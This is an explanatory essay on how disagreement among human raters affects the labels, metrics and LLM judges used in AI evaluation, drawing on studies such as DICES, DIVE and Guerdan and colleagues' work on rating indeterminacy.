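An evaluator who selects a judge by its agreement with the gold labels will reject judge B, the only one that would block all 50 replies. With A or C, the developer would let 20 of them through and would report that 30% of the chatbot's replies are unsafe, although the raters' response sets imply 50%.

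Judge C is more worrying because its forced choices have exactly the same distribution as the human raters'. An evaluator who compared full distributions of forced choices instead of majority votes would give it a perfect score. To see the difference, the evaluator has to compare response sets, for example by summing the squared differences between judge and raters in how often each option appears. For a contested reply, this sum is 0.73 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.25 for C.

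The result depends on the threshold. At τ = 0.9, the human response sets would no longer block the contested replies, B would block 20 too many, and A and C would make every decision correctly. The result also depends on treating "I could defend calling this unsafe" as a reason to block a reply. A developer could reasonably object that when a rater has considered both answers and chosen "safe", that choice is what should count.

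### Testing judges on real rating tasks

To see how much this matters in practice, Guerdan and colleagues built rating tasks from existing datasets. For toxicity, they used Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated as very toxic, toxic, or not toxic (the last option included "unsure"). They sampled comments with observed agreement between 0.2 and 0.5, so the test probably has a larger share of disputed comments than ordinary traffic does. Each LLM judge rated every comment ten times when prompted to pick the one best option, and ten times when prompted to pick all options that could reasonably apply.

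The human raters had made only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated their response sets with a single number, β, the probability that a rater who picked "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". If 30% of raters call a comment toxic and β is 0.3, the share who would accept "toxic" is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. At the 0.5 threshold that the creators of Civil Comments use, this changes the decision from "allow" to "block".

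They then picked the best judge by each of several agreement measures and compared its decisions with those of the judge they would have picked by looking at the decisions directly. They repeated this for different thresholds and values of β. The earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, covers eight commercial models. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers nine models and 11 tasks. It reports that selecting by forced choice can lead to a judge that performs as much as 31% worse than the judge selected with response sets. This is the largest loss across the experiments, not a typical loss or a figure for toxicity in particular.

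The losses arise because judges differ in how they settle doubtful cases. Guerdan and colleagues estimated β for each judge on the fluency of summaries and found values from 0.1 to 0.53. On that task, one distribution-based measure picked GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points of error to the estimate. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the judge with the highest Cohen's kappa also gave the best estimate, so the usual method did no harm.

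Comparing response sets by squared difference selected better judges than any other agreement measure at every value of β. The simulation's design partly guarantees this, because the response sets also define which decisions count as correct. A more useful result for evaluators with old data is that a small sample in which raters gave both forced choices and response sets was enough to estimate F. Judges selected with that estimate were almost as good. If evaluators have only forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the full distributions, which worked nearly as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 or 0.3.

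These numbers depend on several assumptions. The main experiments include no rater error. The fuller model does, but it gives every rater the same error rates and the same tendency when torn between two answers. β can differ between tasks but not between items within a task. A panel like the one in the running example might violate all of these assumptions. If the three strict raters choose "unsafe" whenever they are in doubt and the others choose "safe", an F estimated on one panel will not fit a panel with a different mix. And if a few raters misread the instructions, a model with equal error rates will average their mistakes over all the raters.

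Guerdan and colleagues also tested squared differences with simulated rater error and found that the measure remained reliable. However, they created the judges in that test through random changes unrelated to the human errors. They show mathematically that the ranking of judges can reverse if the human errors shift the ratings toward one judge and away from another. LLM judges learn from human writing, so they could plausibly share some of the raters' mistakes.

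### Tuning a threshold to two raters

A threshold chosen to suit one rater can overrule another. In *Observer Choice and Threshold Selection in Retinal Vessel Segmentation*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tried tuning the threshold to both raters on eye photographs and found no benefit.

The data are 28 photographs from 14 children, with the blood vessels in each photograph traced independently by two people. A model gives every pixel a score, and a threshold turns the scores into a map of vessels. Xu and colleagues measured the overlap between a map and a tracing with the Dice score, which is twice the number of vessel pixels the two share, divided by the sum of their vessel pixel counts. The two people's tracings of the same photograph had an average Dice score of 77.65%.

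Xu and colleagues compared a threshold tuned to the first rater with one tuned to raise the lower of the two raters' scores on each image. With one type of model, the second method chose a different threshold in 19 of 21 runs. But on new images, the lower score averaged 70.45% with the second method and 70.53% with the first. The difference of −0.073 points has a 95% interval from −0.384 to 0.238, so it could easily be zero. Tuning to the average of both raters didn't help either.

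The reason may be that a single threshold makes the whole map fuller or sparser but can't move a vessel from where one rater drew it to where the other did. The two raters marked almost the same share of all pixels as vessel, 6.93% for the first and 6.64% for the second, but they disagreed about 3.05% of pixels. Roughly 1.7% were marked only by the first rater and 1.4% only by the second. In the example of 100 chatbot replies, the strict raters always differ from the others in the same direction, so the threshold matters a great deal there.

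In this small study, each threshold was tuned on only four images, and the models learned from the first rater's tracings alone. Still, the results suggest that a rule won't necessarily serve two raters better just because both helped choose it. The choice of rater for the final test mattered more, since the same maps scored 73.66% against the first rater and 71.06% against the second.

### High overall agreement and poor choices

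A judge can also agree fairly well with its reference across a dataset and still choose badly on individual items. Developers often generate several replies to one prompt and show the user the one a judge scores highest. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this practice on 5,000 prompts with four candidate replies each, using an August 2025 version of GPT-5 as the judge.

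The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But its picks achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would. It picked the best of the four replies 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Landesberg explains the gap by splitting each score into the average for its prompt and the reply's deviation from that average. Differences between prompts make up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Some prompts get better replies than others, and the judge tracks this well enough to raise the overall correlation. But this doesn't help it choose among four replies to the same prompt, and the correlation within prompts is 0.27. Easy items inflate kappa in much the same way.

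The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two replies to the same prompt tied in about 67% of comparisons. Asking it directly which of two replies was better reduced the ties and raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21% to 61% on a set of 7,000 pairs. Those pairs include 500 with one deliberately unhelpful reply, which inflates the figure. Landesberg also found that the gains did not always carry over to choosing among four replies.

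This finding is about how to measure a judge's performance, not about the erasure of minority views, since the reference is one fixed score per reply. Landesberg accepts that the overall correlation can still help a team find out which of two chatbots is better on average, but a team that uses a judge to make individual decisions should test those decisions.

### More items or more raters

Evaluators with a limited number of ratings also have to decide how many items to include and how many people should rate each one. With 1,000 ratings, they could have one person rate each of 1,000 items, or 20 people rate each of 50. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarize *Forest vs Tree*, their simulation study of this trade-off with Deepak Pandita and Christopher Homan. The forest is many items with few raters each, and the tree is few items with many raters each.

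They drew on four collections of ratings:

- 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people rated for toxicity
- DICES, in which 123 people rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety
- D3code, with 4,554 items that 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness
- 2,000 tweets about jobs, with five raters each

The simulations vary the scale from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. Each run compares two artificial models. Model A gives answers from the same distribution as the human raters, and model B gives slightly distorted ones. B is worse by design, and the simulations test how many ratings are needed to show it. The simulator measures A's lead over B, then repeatedly mixes the two models' answers at random and measures the lead again. If a lead as large as the original appears in fewer than 5% of the mixed runs, there were enough ratings.

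Korn and Welty report that the best split between items and raters depends on the measure. More items generally help more than extra raters if a model only has to match the majority vote, but extra raters help more if the measure covers the whole range of opinions.

Under majority vote, each item counts as one hit or one miss. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the standard error of its accuracy is about 1 percentage point with 900 items and 3 points with 100. Rating each of the 100 items nine times would make the labels steadier only on contested items, because when everybody agrees, one rater gives the same label as nine.

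Measuring the range of opinions on an item requires more than one rating. For example, if 30% of people consider a reply unsafe, a model that predicts 30% is exactly right, while a model that predicts 0% ignores the minority. With one rater, the observed share is either 0% or 100%. Its average distance from the prediction is 0.42 for the first model (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) and 0.30 for the second, so the second model scores better. Adding thousands of similar replies with one rater each would only make an evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking. With ten raters per reply, the average distance falls to 0.11 for the first model and stays at 0.30 for the second.

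Most researchers use one to five raters per item. Korn and Welty conclude that this is often too few, and that it often takes more than ten to get reliable results that reflect the range of opinion. They also found that around 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the evaluator balances the number of items against the number of raters per item well. With ten raters per item, 1,000 ratings would cover 100 items.

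### Following the same raters across items

*Forest vs Tree* treats the ratings of different items as independent. But in most datasets each person rates many items, and someone who is strict about one reply is likely to be strict about the next. Twenty ratings from one strict person therefore contain less information about the public than one rating from each of twenty different people.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, reran the comparison with this in mind. In DICES, every rater judged every conversation, so the simulation draws a set of raters and keeps each one's answers across all the items. People rated the toxicity comments in batches of 20, so for those it draws whole batches and keeps the same raters within each. They compared both methods with the simpler one of drawing new raters for every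 item. The table covers the case where 30% of model B's answers were disturbed at random. It gives the smallest budget at which the test could distinguish the two models, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

| Data and measure | New raters for every item | Same raters across items |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, majority-vote accuracy | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item |
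| DICES, mean gap between distributions | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| Toxicity, majority-vote accuracy | 500 ratings, 1 per item | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item |
| Toxicity, mean gap between distributions | 500 ratings, 9 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |

Keeping track of the raters never reduced the necessary budget. For the toxicity comments, the budget doubled or grew fivefold. For DICES, the budget for accuracy stayed the same, but the result only just passed the significance test, with a p-value of 0.045 instead of 0.019. Pandita and colleagues advise people who build evaluation datasets to consider using more raters per item.

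When majority votes were compared by accuracy, one rater per item worked best on the toxicity comments, as *Forest vs Tree* would suggest, but 40 worked best on DICES. Perhaps raters are so divided on some conversations that a small panel cannot establish what the majority thinks. Comparing full distributions on DICES took fewer ratings than comparing majority votes, 1,000 against 5,000. But with 100 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover just ten conversations, which was enough to detect random disturbance in a simulation but would leave most kinds of unsafe reply untested.

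For minority judgments, the most important assumption is that the disturbance is random. Model B is worse because some of its answers are arbitrary, whereas a judge that follows the majority on every contested reply is wrong about the same people each time. On the 100 replies, that judge's majority-vote accuracy is 100%, and a larger budget will only confirm that score.

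## Published records of how agreement targets are used

The most direct evidence of how often real projects drop raters or items because of disagreement comes from papers in which researchers describe how they built their datasets. Simulations can't show this. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 papers that had introduced text datasets by late 2022. Of these, 314 reported that people had labeled or checked the data.

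| What the papers reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating agreement | 156 | about 50% |
| Filtering by agreement | 29 | 9% |
| Removing raters | 39 | 13% |
| Majority vote | 68 | 34% |
| A person settling each item | 29 | 14% |
| A statistical model such as Dawid and Skene's | 2 | 1% |
| No stated method of combining answers | 92 | 46% |

(The last four percentages cover only papers in which several answers had to become one.)

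A minority of papers reported filtering by agreement, and majority vote was the most common stated rule. The true figures may be higher, since Klie and colleagues could count only what the papers disclosed. The raters removed in 39 papers were not necessarily dissenters, because project leaders find poor raters by reading their work as well as by measuring how far their labels are from the majority's. Klie and colleagues advise finding out why raters disagree before filtering anything, and they prefer improving the guidelines to deleting items.

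Reporting on rating tasks has improved since 2018 but is still patchy. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an LLM to extract details of 2,667 rating tasks from 1,603 language-technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers said where the raters came from for 90% of the tasks but mentioned rater training for only 19%. Many omitted agreement values and the method for settling disagreements. Studies that used raters to evaluate a model's output gave less detail than studies that built datasets.

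Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution that researchers may have followed a practice without reporting it. But without those details, readers can't tell whether the raters agreed or the researchers removed those who disagreed.

### What a critical review found

*The Consensus Trap*, the review by Munir and colleagues, covers a wider set of practices. It began with 30,897 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at seven venues. A keyword search reduced these to 3,043, screening titles and abstracts left 489, and reading the full texts left 346.

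Munir and colleagues conclude that majority vote often silences minorities on subjective tasks such as judging toxicity, and that the resulting consensus typically reflects a Western, white, male perspective. They also argue that high agreement requires "eliminating divergent annotators or labels". That goes too far, since clearer instructions can also raise agreement.

The review's more specific criticism of rater selection is that projects tend to recognize formal credentials as expertise and overlook relevant experience. In one example, raters from a region often flagged exaggerated depictions of it as harmful, while outsiders might call the same depictions representative. A project that recruited only outsiders could have high agreement and no record of the objection.

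The review also describes a shift from people writing labels to people checking labels that a model proposed. Raters are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work of disputing it. Two raters who see the same suggestion may therefore agree partly because both accepted it.

The selection of papers limits what the review can show. About 74% of the 346 papers came from three venues: CHI and CSCW, which focus on how people use and work with computers, and FAccT, which focuses on fairness and accountability. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, supplied 16,453 of the original papers but only 18 of the final 346, partly because Munir and colleagues applied a stricter keyword filter there. They also left out journals and workshops.

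The review started from the premise that treating disagreement as noise is a fallacy, then grouped papers by theme. This is a good way to find out how minority judgments can disappear, but it can't estimate how often they do, and it isn't a balanced test of when consensus improves labels.

### Agreement in safety datasets for three languages

In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited the Hausa, Swahili and French portions of 21 AI safety resources, counting each language in each resource as a separate slice. Only six of the 25 slices came with an agreement coefficient for the ratings in that language, and the values ranged from 0.13 to 0.75.

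Some of the other 19 had no coefficient to report. One French collection of 25,000 prompts, for example, has no human harm labels. Some resources gave a single figure for many languages together, or measured how well an LLM judge matched people, which the audit did not count. In at least one case, researchers had limited repeated rating to protect people from abusive material. Onuoha and colleagues accept that reason, but point out that languages with few available raters then have the least-checked data.

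The lowest value, 0.13, came from the Kenyan part of XTREMESPEECH, a collection of hateful and extreme online speech. Its creators had recruited local fact-checkers to sort passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech. Onuoha and colleagues read the low agreement as evidence about these categories, reasoning that if trained local people can't apply a distinction consistently, their community probably doesn't share it. They add that agreement was highest where the language community had designed its own categories.

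This explanation is plausible, but six coefficients from different tasks can't establish it. AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset for African languages, uses the categories hateful, abusive and neutral for both Hausa and Swahili. Kappa was 0.75 for Hausa and 0.55 for Swahili, so something besides the categories must have affected agreement, perhaps the raters or the mix of posts.

The audit's scoring is also hard to reconcile with its interpretation. Onuoha and colleagues count agreement below conventional thresholds as a gap in a dataset, and they rate the gap for Swahili "severe" because its agreement values were the lowest. XTREMESPEECH's creators had published their low figure and discussed it openly. A dataset builder who expects such scoring has a reason to simplify the categories until raters agree, even if the finer distinctions matter.

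### Decisions that used a coefficient

Some papers report exactly which decision they based on an agreement coefficient. In *Pothen*, Jiang, Kabir and colleagues (2026) built a test of whether AI models can identify a museum object's title, culture, period, origin and maker from a photograph. They needed an LLM judge to compare the models' answers with museum records, so they tried four judges on 3,187 answers that people had already marked. Their rule was to use the judge with the highest overall kappa to score the entire benchmark.

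DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash won with a kappa of 0.787, ahead of GPT-4.1-mini with 0.753. When DeepSeek marked the same answers again in the full run, its kappa was 0.759. Its lead over GPT-4.1-mini (0.034) was therefore only slightly larger than the difference between its two runs (0.028).

Kappa was also little help in detecting a difference that affected the results. Of 584 outputs with complete human marks, people judged the culture, period, origin and maker all correct in 44, while the judge did so in 64. This is a clear case of selection by kappa, but it isn't evidence that a minority view disappeared, because the reference answers came from museum records.

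Kunilovskaya and colleagues chose a model in a similar way. They compared six LLMs' answers with a set of human answers and used Gemini-3.1-Pro, which had the highest alpha (0.606). Alpha between the human raters was 0.585. They describe that level as decent, although it is too low to rely on under Krippendorff's bands.

They had also dropped papers from the human set if raters still disagreed about the number of rating tasks after a third opinion, or if at least two raters found more than three tasks that were hard to label. This left 41 of the 61 papers. The reported alpha therefore covers only papers whose structure people could agree on, but the chosen model went on to process 1,603 papers that nobody had screened this way.

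*CitePrism* (Mahesh, Gowda and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that scores the relevance of a manuscript's references from 0 to 100 and flags doubtful ones for an editor. On a single manuscript with 104 references, a threshold of 17 gave a kappa of 0.429 against human labels. At that threshold, the system flagged all 21 references that people had labeled irrelevant and 29 of the 83 they had labeled relevant.

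All the errors were false alarms, which an editor may prefer to missed problems, but kappa alone doesn't show which kind of error occurred. Mahesh and colleagues selected the threshold on the same manuscript and say they did not systematically optimize it, so the paper documents a threshold and the resulting kappa but not a search for the highest kappa. They also did not measure agreement between human raters.

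Companies that sell ratings describe their checks in less detail. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, compares rater agreement with "anticipated standards" that depend on how subjective the task is. It also gives raters "golden" tasks that experts have already answered. The company acknowledges that agreement does not imply accuracy, and that on subjective tasks raters may represent different parts of a population. It does not state the standards or explain what happens to ratings that fall short.

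Agreement can also influence how evaluators ask a question. According to Scale AI, Stability AI used agreement and rater engagement to choose between designs for its rating interface and categories.

Developers don't always enforce a published threshold. Onuoha and colleagues describe a project that required a translation-quality score of at least 70. Its developers released the Hausa policy texts even though they scored 66.37.

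### When pay depends on matching other raters

Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, let buyers make payment depend on agreement. Its *HIT Review Policies* describes an optional rule that compares workers' answers and automatically rejects the work of anyone whose agreement score falls below a chosen number.

In Amazon's example, three workers answer four questions about a garment. One writes "sweater" where the others write "coat", and another writes "green" where the others write "blue". For the fourth question, the workers type "Furry", "fur" and "furr", so it has no agreed answer and doesn't count. The workers who wrote "sweater" and "green" each score 66%, so a rejection threshold of 70 would reject them both.

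The buyer also chooses how large a majority must be before an answer counts as agreed. Suppose the 100 chatbot replies from the earlier example formed one task, and the system rejected the work of any rater who scored below 90%. If an answer needs more than 60% support, "safe" becomes the agreed answer for the 20 contested replies, so the three strict raters score 80% and have their work rejected. If it needs more than 75%, the contested replies don't count toward the scores, and all ten raters score 100%.

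Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Review Policy Use Cases* still describes the policy of comparing workers' answers, although Amazon retired that version of the software in 2019. It shows that buyers could reject work for low agreement but doesn't report how many did.

Edelman, Moss and Rosenzweig, writing for the research-participant company CloudResearch, explain that a worker whose submission is rejected receives no pay for the task and gets a lower approval rating. Munir and colleagues cite three studies to support the claim that the threat of non-payment leads workers, particularly in the Global South, to suppress their own views and guess what the buyer wants. They call this "performative alignment".

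If one of the three strict raters recorded "safe" for this reason, agreement would rise before the evaluator filtered anything, and the dataset would not record the objection. The review does not estimate how many ratings change this way. It recommends paying workers for their time instead of per task, and letting them refuse tasks without penalty.

### Agreement as a gatekeeper

In *Beyond Agreement*, education researchers Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) argue that relying too heavily on agreement as a "gatekeeper" to decide which data are good enough can reward shallow labels and discourage valid alternative readings. They would keep agreement but add other checks, especially whether labels predict something that matters outside the rating task.

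In one example, trainee tutors wrote replies to a student's mistake and also answered multiple-choice questions about the same skill. Human grades for the written replies correlated at 0.42 with the multiple-choice scores, while grades from LearnLM, an AI model, correlated at 0.48. This comparison suggests that the model's grades were about as useful as the human ones, and it doesn't require the two sets of grades to match. A stronger test is whether students learn more when their tutors follow the recommended strategies. For the antidepressant reply, the equivalent would be evidence about how patients fare when they stop the drug within two weeks.

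Thomas and colleagues still use agreement to support some of the alternatives they present. One is to ask raters which of two student answers is better instead of having them grade each one separately. In an experiment on short answers, this raised accuracy by 13% and alpha from 0.66 to 0.80. In another example, kappa rose from 0.486 to 0.851 after experts discussed their disagreements about whether texts were factually consistent, but only the first figure comes from independent ratings.

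The same factual-consistency study also shows why buyers want some kind of check before they accept ratings. Kappa among the Mechanical Turk workers was 0.074, little better than chance. Edelman and colleagues argue that bad actors can exploit the system when researchers never reject clearly fraudulent work. A buyer who pays for thousands of ratings cannot reread them all, but can easily measure agreement, and very low agreement on a task with clear answers is a warning that the ratings may be unreliable.

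But a buyer can look for careless work without requiring agreement on every item. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) asked raters to give a rationale for each judgment of a web page's relevance. Across more than 10,000 judgments on Mechanical Turk, they found that this made the ratings more reliable and easier to check. If one rater disagrees with seven others and writes that two weeks is too short to come off some antidepressants, the buyer can evaluate that reason.

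Amazon's documentation describes another option, in which a buyer mixes five photos with known answers into a set of 20 and accepts the work if the rater gets at least four of the five right. If none of the five is contested, this can catch random clicking without penalizing anyone for an unusual opinion on the other 15.

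## Safety ratings examined rater by rater

DICES, which supplied some of the ratings for the panel-size simulations, includes every rater's answers along with the rater's gender, age group and ethnicity, so researchers can check whose judgments a single label would leave out. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, built it to study how views of chatbot safety differ between people. For the more heavily rated of its two parts, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer, and the raters judged the chatbot's last reply.

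### From sixteen answers to one rating

For each conversation, the raters answered 16 safety questions covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations such as promoting a brand or a celebrity. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, Aroyo and colleagues counted the conversation as unsafe for that rater. If there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", they counted it as unsure, and otherwise as safe. Just over 60% of the ratings came out as safe, 33% as unsafe and 6% as unsure.

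This rule makes an "unsafe" rating easy to reach. Suppose a rater accidentally clicks "yes" on 2% of questions. Over 16 questions, the chance of at least one accidental "yes" is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%.

The rule can also make different objections look like agreement. Suppose 21 of 104 raters object to a reply as hateful, another 21 as false and another 21 as medically harmful. Then 63 raters, or 61%, call the conversation unsafe. But about 80% of raters answered "no" to each of the three questions, so the conversation would pass if each question were put to a separate majority vote.

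Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes the screening of both parts of the dataset in more detail. Although the project was designed to preserve disagreement, the researchers also flagged raters who disagreed unusually often with others. They inspected each flagged rater's answers by hand before removing anyone.

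According to the published counts, the screening removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, so the remaining panel of 104 was 55% women. This may only be because more men rushed through the task. The released data still include the 19 removed raters, so other researchers can check how much excluding them changed the results.

### A third of the majority labels differ from the expert's

Each conversation also has a gold label, which one of the company's trust and safety experts assigned and a pool of five experts verified. The crowd's majority label differed from the gold label on 34% of the 350 conversations (about 119). The expert rated the conversation unsafe and the crowd rated it safe in 30% of the 350 (about 105), and the reverse happened in 4% (about 14).

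A larger crowd would hardly change this result. With 104 ratings per conversation, the majority is already stable unless the vote is close, so most of the gap must come from a difference between the expert and this pool of raters, not from chance in who was sampled. Accidental "yes" answers can't explain the gap either, because they would have made the crowd stricter, and it was much more lenient than the expert.

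Even when most raters called a conversation safe, as many as 51 could have agreed with the expert that it was unsafe. If the evaluator set the threshold for an unsafe label below half the raters, the crowd's labels would probably match the expert's on some of the 105 conversations, but more of the conversations the expert called safe would also be labeled unsafe.

None of this establishes who was right. The experts who supplied the gold labels also write the company's rating guidelines, so their labels are good evidence of what the company's policy forbids. They may notice risks that most people overlook, but they may also enforce rules that matter little to a user's safety, such as the one against endorsing brands. If the five verifying experts could see the first expert's answer, their approval is weaker evidence than five independent ratings would be. To settle the question, a researcher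 would need evidence from outside the ratings, such as what happened to people who received similar replies.

Two groups of raters can each be reliable and still disagree with each other. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalyzed ratings of 1,600 news summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. For coherence, the reliability of the mean rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, but the two sets of means correlated at only 0.04. An LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.57 with the experts' means and 0.03 with the crowdworkers'. The experts' ratings depended partly on which system had written a summary, while the crowdworkers' ratings varied with the source article. The procedure may account for some of the difference, because the experts, unlike the crowdworkers, had seen one another's scores before their final round.

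### Differences between demographic groups

In one DICES conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan and colleagues report that 61 of the 104 raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence in the United States made Black raters more sensitive to the reply.

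The makeup of a small panel could therefore decide the label. If an evaluator drew five people at random from a large pool with the White raters' views, a majority would call the reply unsafe about 25% of the time, compared with about 84% for a pool with the Black raters' views. But Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and the groups are small enough that the 95% interval for the 34-point difference runs from roughly 7 to 60 points.

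Homan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to ratings of all 1,340 conversations in the two parts of DICES, giving each of 252 raters a personal level of strictness and each conversation its own level of risk. They found no clear effect of ethnicity or gender alone, but some combinations of the two were linked to different ratings. The odds that an East Asian woman would rate a conversation unsafe were 53.5% lower than for a White man, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to choose something other than "safe". Comparing only men with women would have hidden these differences, because the two groups of women differed from White raters in opposite directions.

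Adding demographic information barely improved the model. The identities of the rater and the conversation alone accounted for 59% of the variance in the ratings, and adding ethnicity, gender, age, education and the round of data collection raised this to 60%. Background may still matter more than this one-point increase suggests, because each rater's personal strictness already includes any effect of their background. The added variables by themselves accounted for 28%, but that figure includes the round of data collection, which had the largest effect of all and partly reflects differences in the conversations.

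Some of the other results are shaky. The study's summary highlights the sensitivity of Indigenous raters, but there were only ten of them. For age, the text reports about 35% fewer "safe" ratings with each older group, but according to the caption of the corresponding figure, "unsafe" ratings fall with age.

A larger study, *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), found small average differences. Raters for its dataset of AI-generated images, *DIVE*, were recruited in 30 groups that combined two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. The 637 people who remained after quality checks rated 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the resulting image from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful", and each pair received at least 20 to 30 ratings. Agreement was low, at 0.24, partly because Rastogi and colleagues had deliberately chosen pairs that divided earlier raters.

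Each group difference is the probability that a rater from one group gives a higher harm score than a rater from another. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gen Z higher than Gen X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but with about 32,000 responses even a trivial difference can be. The age difference is close to zero. The largest value, 0.57, corresponds to about a quarter of a standard deviation if the scores follow a bell curve, so a rater's ethnicity poorly predicts how they will rate an image. The differences were smaller when raters estimated how harmful other people would find an image. If an evaluator asks "is this harmful?" without specifying to whom, raters who think of the public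 may therefore give more uniform answers than raters who think of themselves.

Small average differences between groups can still change labels. For each image, Rastogi and colleagues drew a panel of five ratings from one group and another five from everyone else, averaged each panel's ratings, and applied a threshold to label the image safe or unsafe. They repeated this 100 times and kept the images that one panel called unsafe and the other called safe in at least half of the draws. In the bias category, Black, Latino and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 images that the other raters' panels passed, or about 5–6% of the category's 450 images. Few labels depend on the panel's ethnicity, but those that do are concentrated in the bias category, where one would expect a targeted group to notice more.

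Raters within a group also disagreed. Rastogi and colleagues divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with outsiders. The highest ratio was 1.39, for Black Gen Z raters. At that ratio, a group whose agreement with outsiders was 0.20 would have an internal agreement of 0.28, which is still low. A panel with one member from each group could therefore miss much of the disagreement inside the groups.

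Experts were the stricter side in DICES, but here that depended on the type of harm. The raters trained in safety policy missed many images that the demographically diverse raters flagged for bias, but did better on sexual and violent images. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), an earlier study of AI-generated images, also found the most disagreement on bias, but its experts rated some violent images unsafe that the diverse raters considered safe. Replacing experts with a crowd, or the reverse, would therefore make the labels stricter for some harms and more lenient for others. Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic information about the policy raters, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from that of background.

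### Different thresholds or different rankings

Two groups can have different average scores because one is stricter, or because they disagree about which items are worse. The distinction matters when combining their ratings. A strict group flags everything a lenient group does and more, like the three strict raters in the example of 100 replies. If the groups rank the items differently, changing the threshold cannot make their labels match.

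*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) introduces measures that separate how raters use a scale from how well their scores track severity. Some raters use only the ends of a five-point scale and others stay close to one score, although both may notice the same violations. The measures check whether a rater's higher scores go with a greater chance of a violation, and whether the rater scores violations above other items.

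To calculate this, Mishra and colleagues use either trained raters or the rest of the crowd as the reference for what counts as a violation. They suggest selecting raters who respond strongly to severity. If the crowd is the reference, a rater who is merely strict would do well, but one with a defensible minority view of which images are worse would look unresponsive and might not be selected.

Narayanan remarks in an appendix that demographic groups in DICES differ in where they place the safety threshold, not in which conversations they flag. The remark is based on Narayanan's own earlier analysis and comes without figures. If the remark holds, a developer could represent much of the difference between groups by choosing the threshold openly. The image studies suggest this wouldn't always work, because which group is stricter depends on the type of harm.

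### Inferring the rules that raters follow

Averages also leave out what raters objected to. Asking them to explain every rating is expensive, and their explanations may not match how they actually decided. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead infer each rater's rules from the ratings:

1. Language models draw up a list of safety-related concepts, such as "false factual claims presented as true" or the chatbot changing the subject, and mark which of them each conversation contains.
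2. For each rater, a program searches for combinations of concepts that predict an "unsafe" rating. A conversation counts as safe unless at least one combination is present.
3. The researchers compare two raters, or two groups, by listing the combinations that appear in only one set of rules.

The method was first tested on LLMs acting as raters. The inferred rules correctly predicted between 71% and 83% of the LLMs' ratings of new text. In another test, one copy of GPT-4o was told to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules revealed the difference.

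Applying the method to DICES revealed that some raters had marked conversations unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot answered safely. This was a plain error, since the instructions asked only about the chatbot's reply. Some of these ratings may come from the 19 people whom DICES's creators had excluded, because Oesterling and colleagues included all 123 raters in their description of the data.

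Other disagreements came from gaps in the instructions. Some raters considered it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject when a user said something offensive, because it had not corrected the user. Others objected when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The gold labels for these examples were "safe", but the policy did not clearly cover them. Aroyo and colleagues had acknowledged that they could not fully separate sincere disagreement from rater error, poor task design and poor items.

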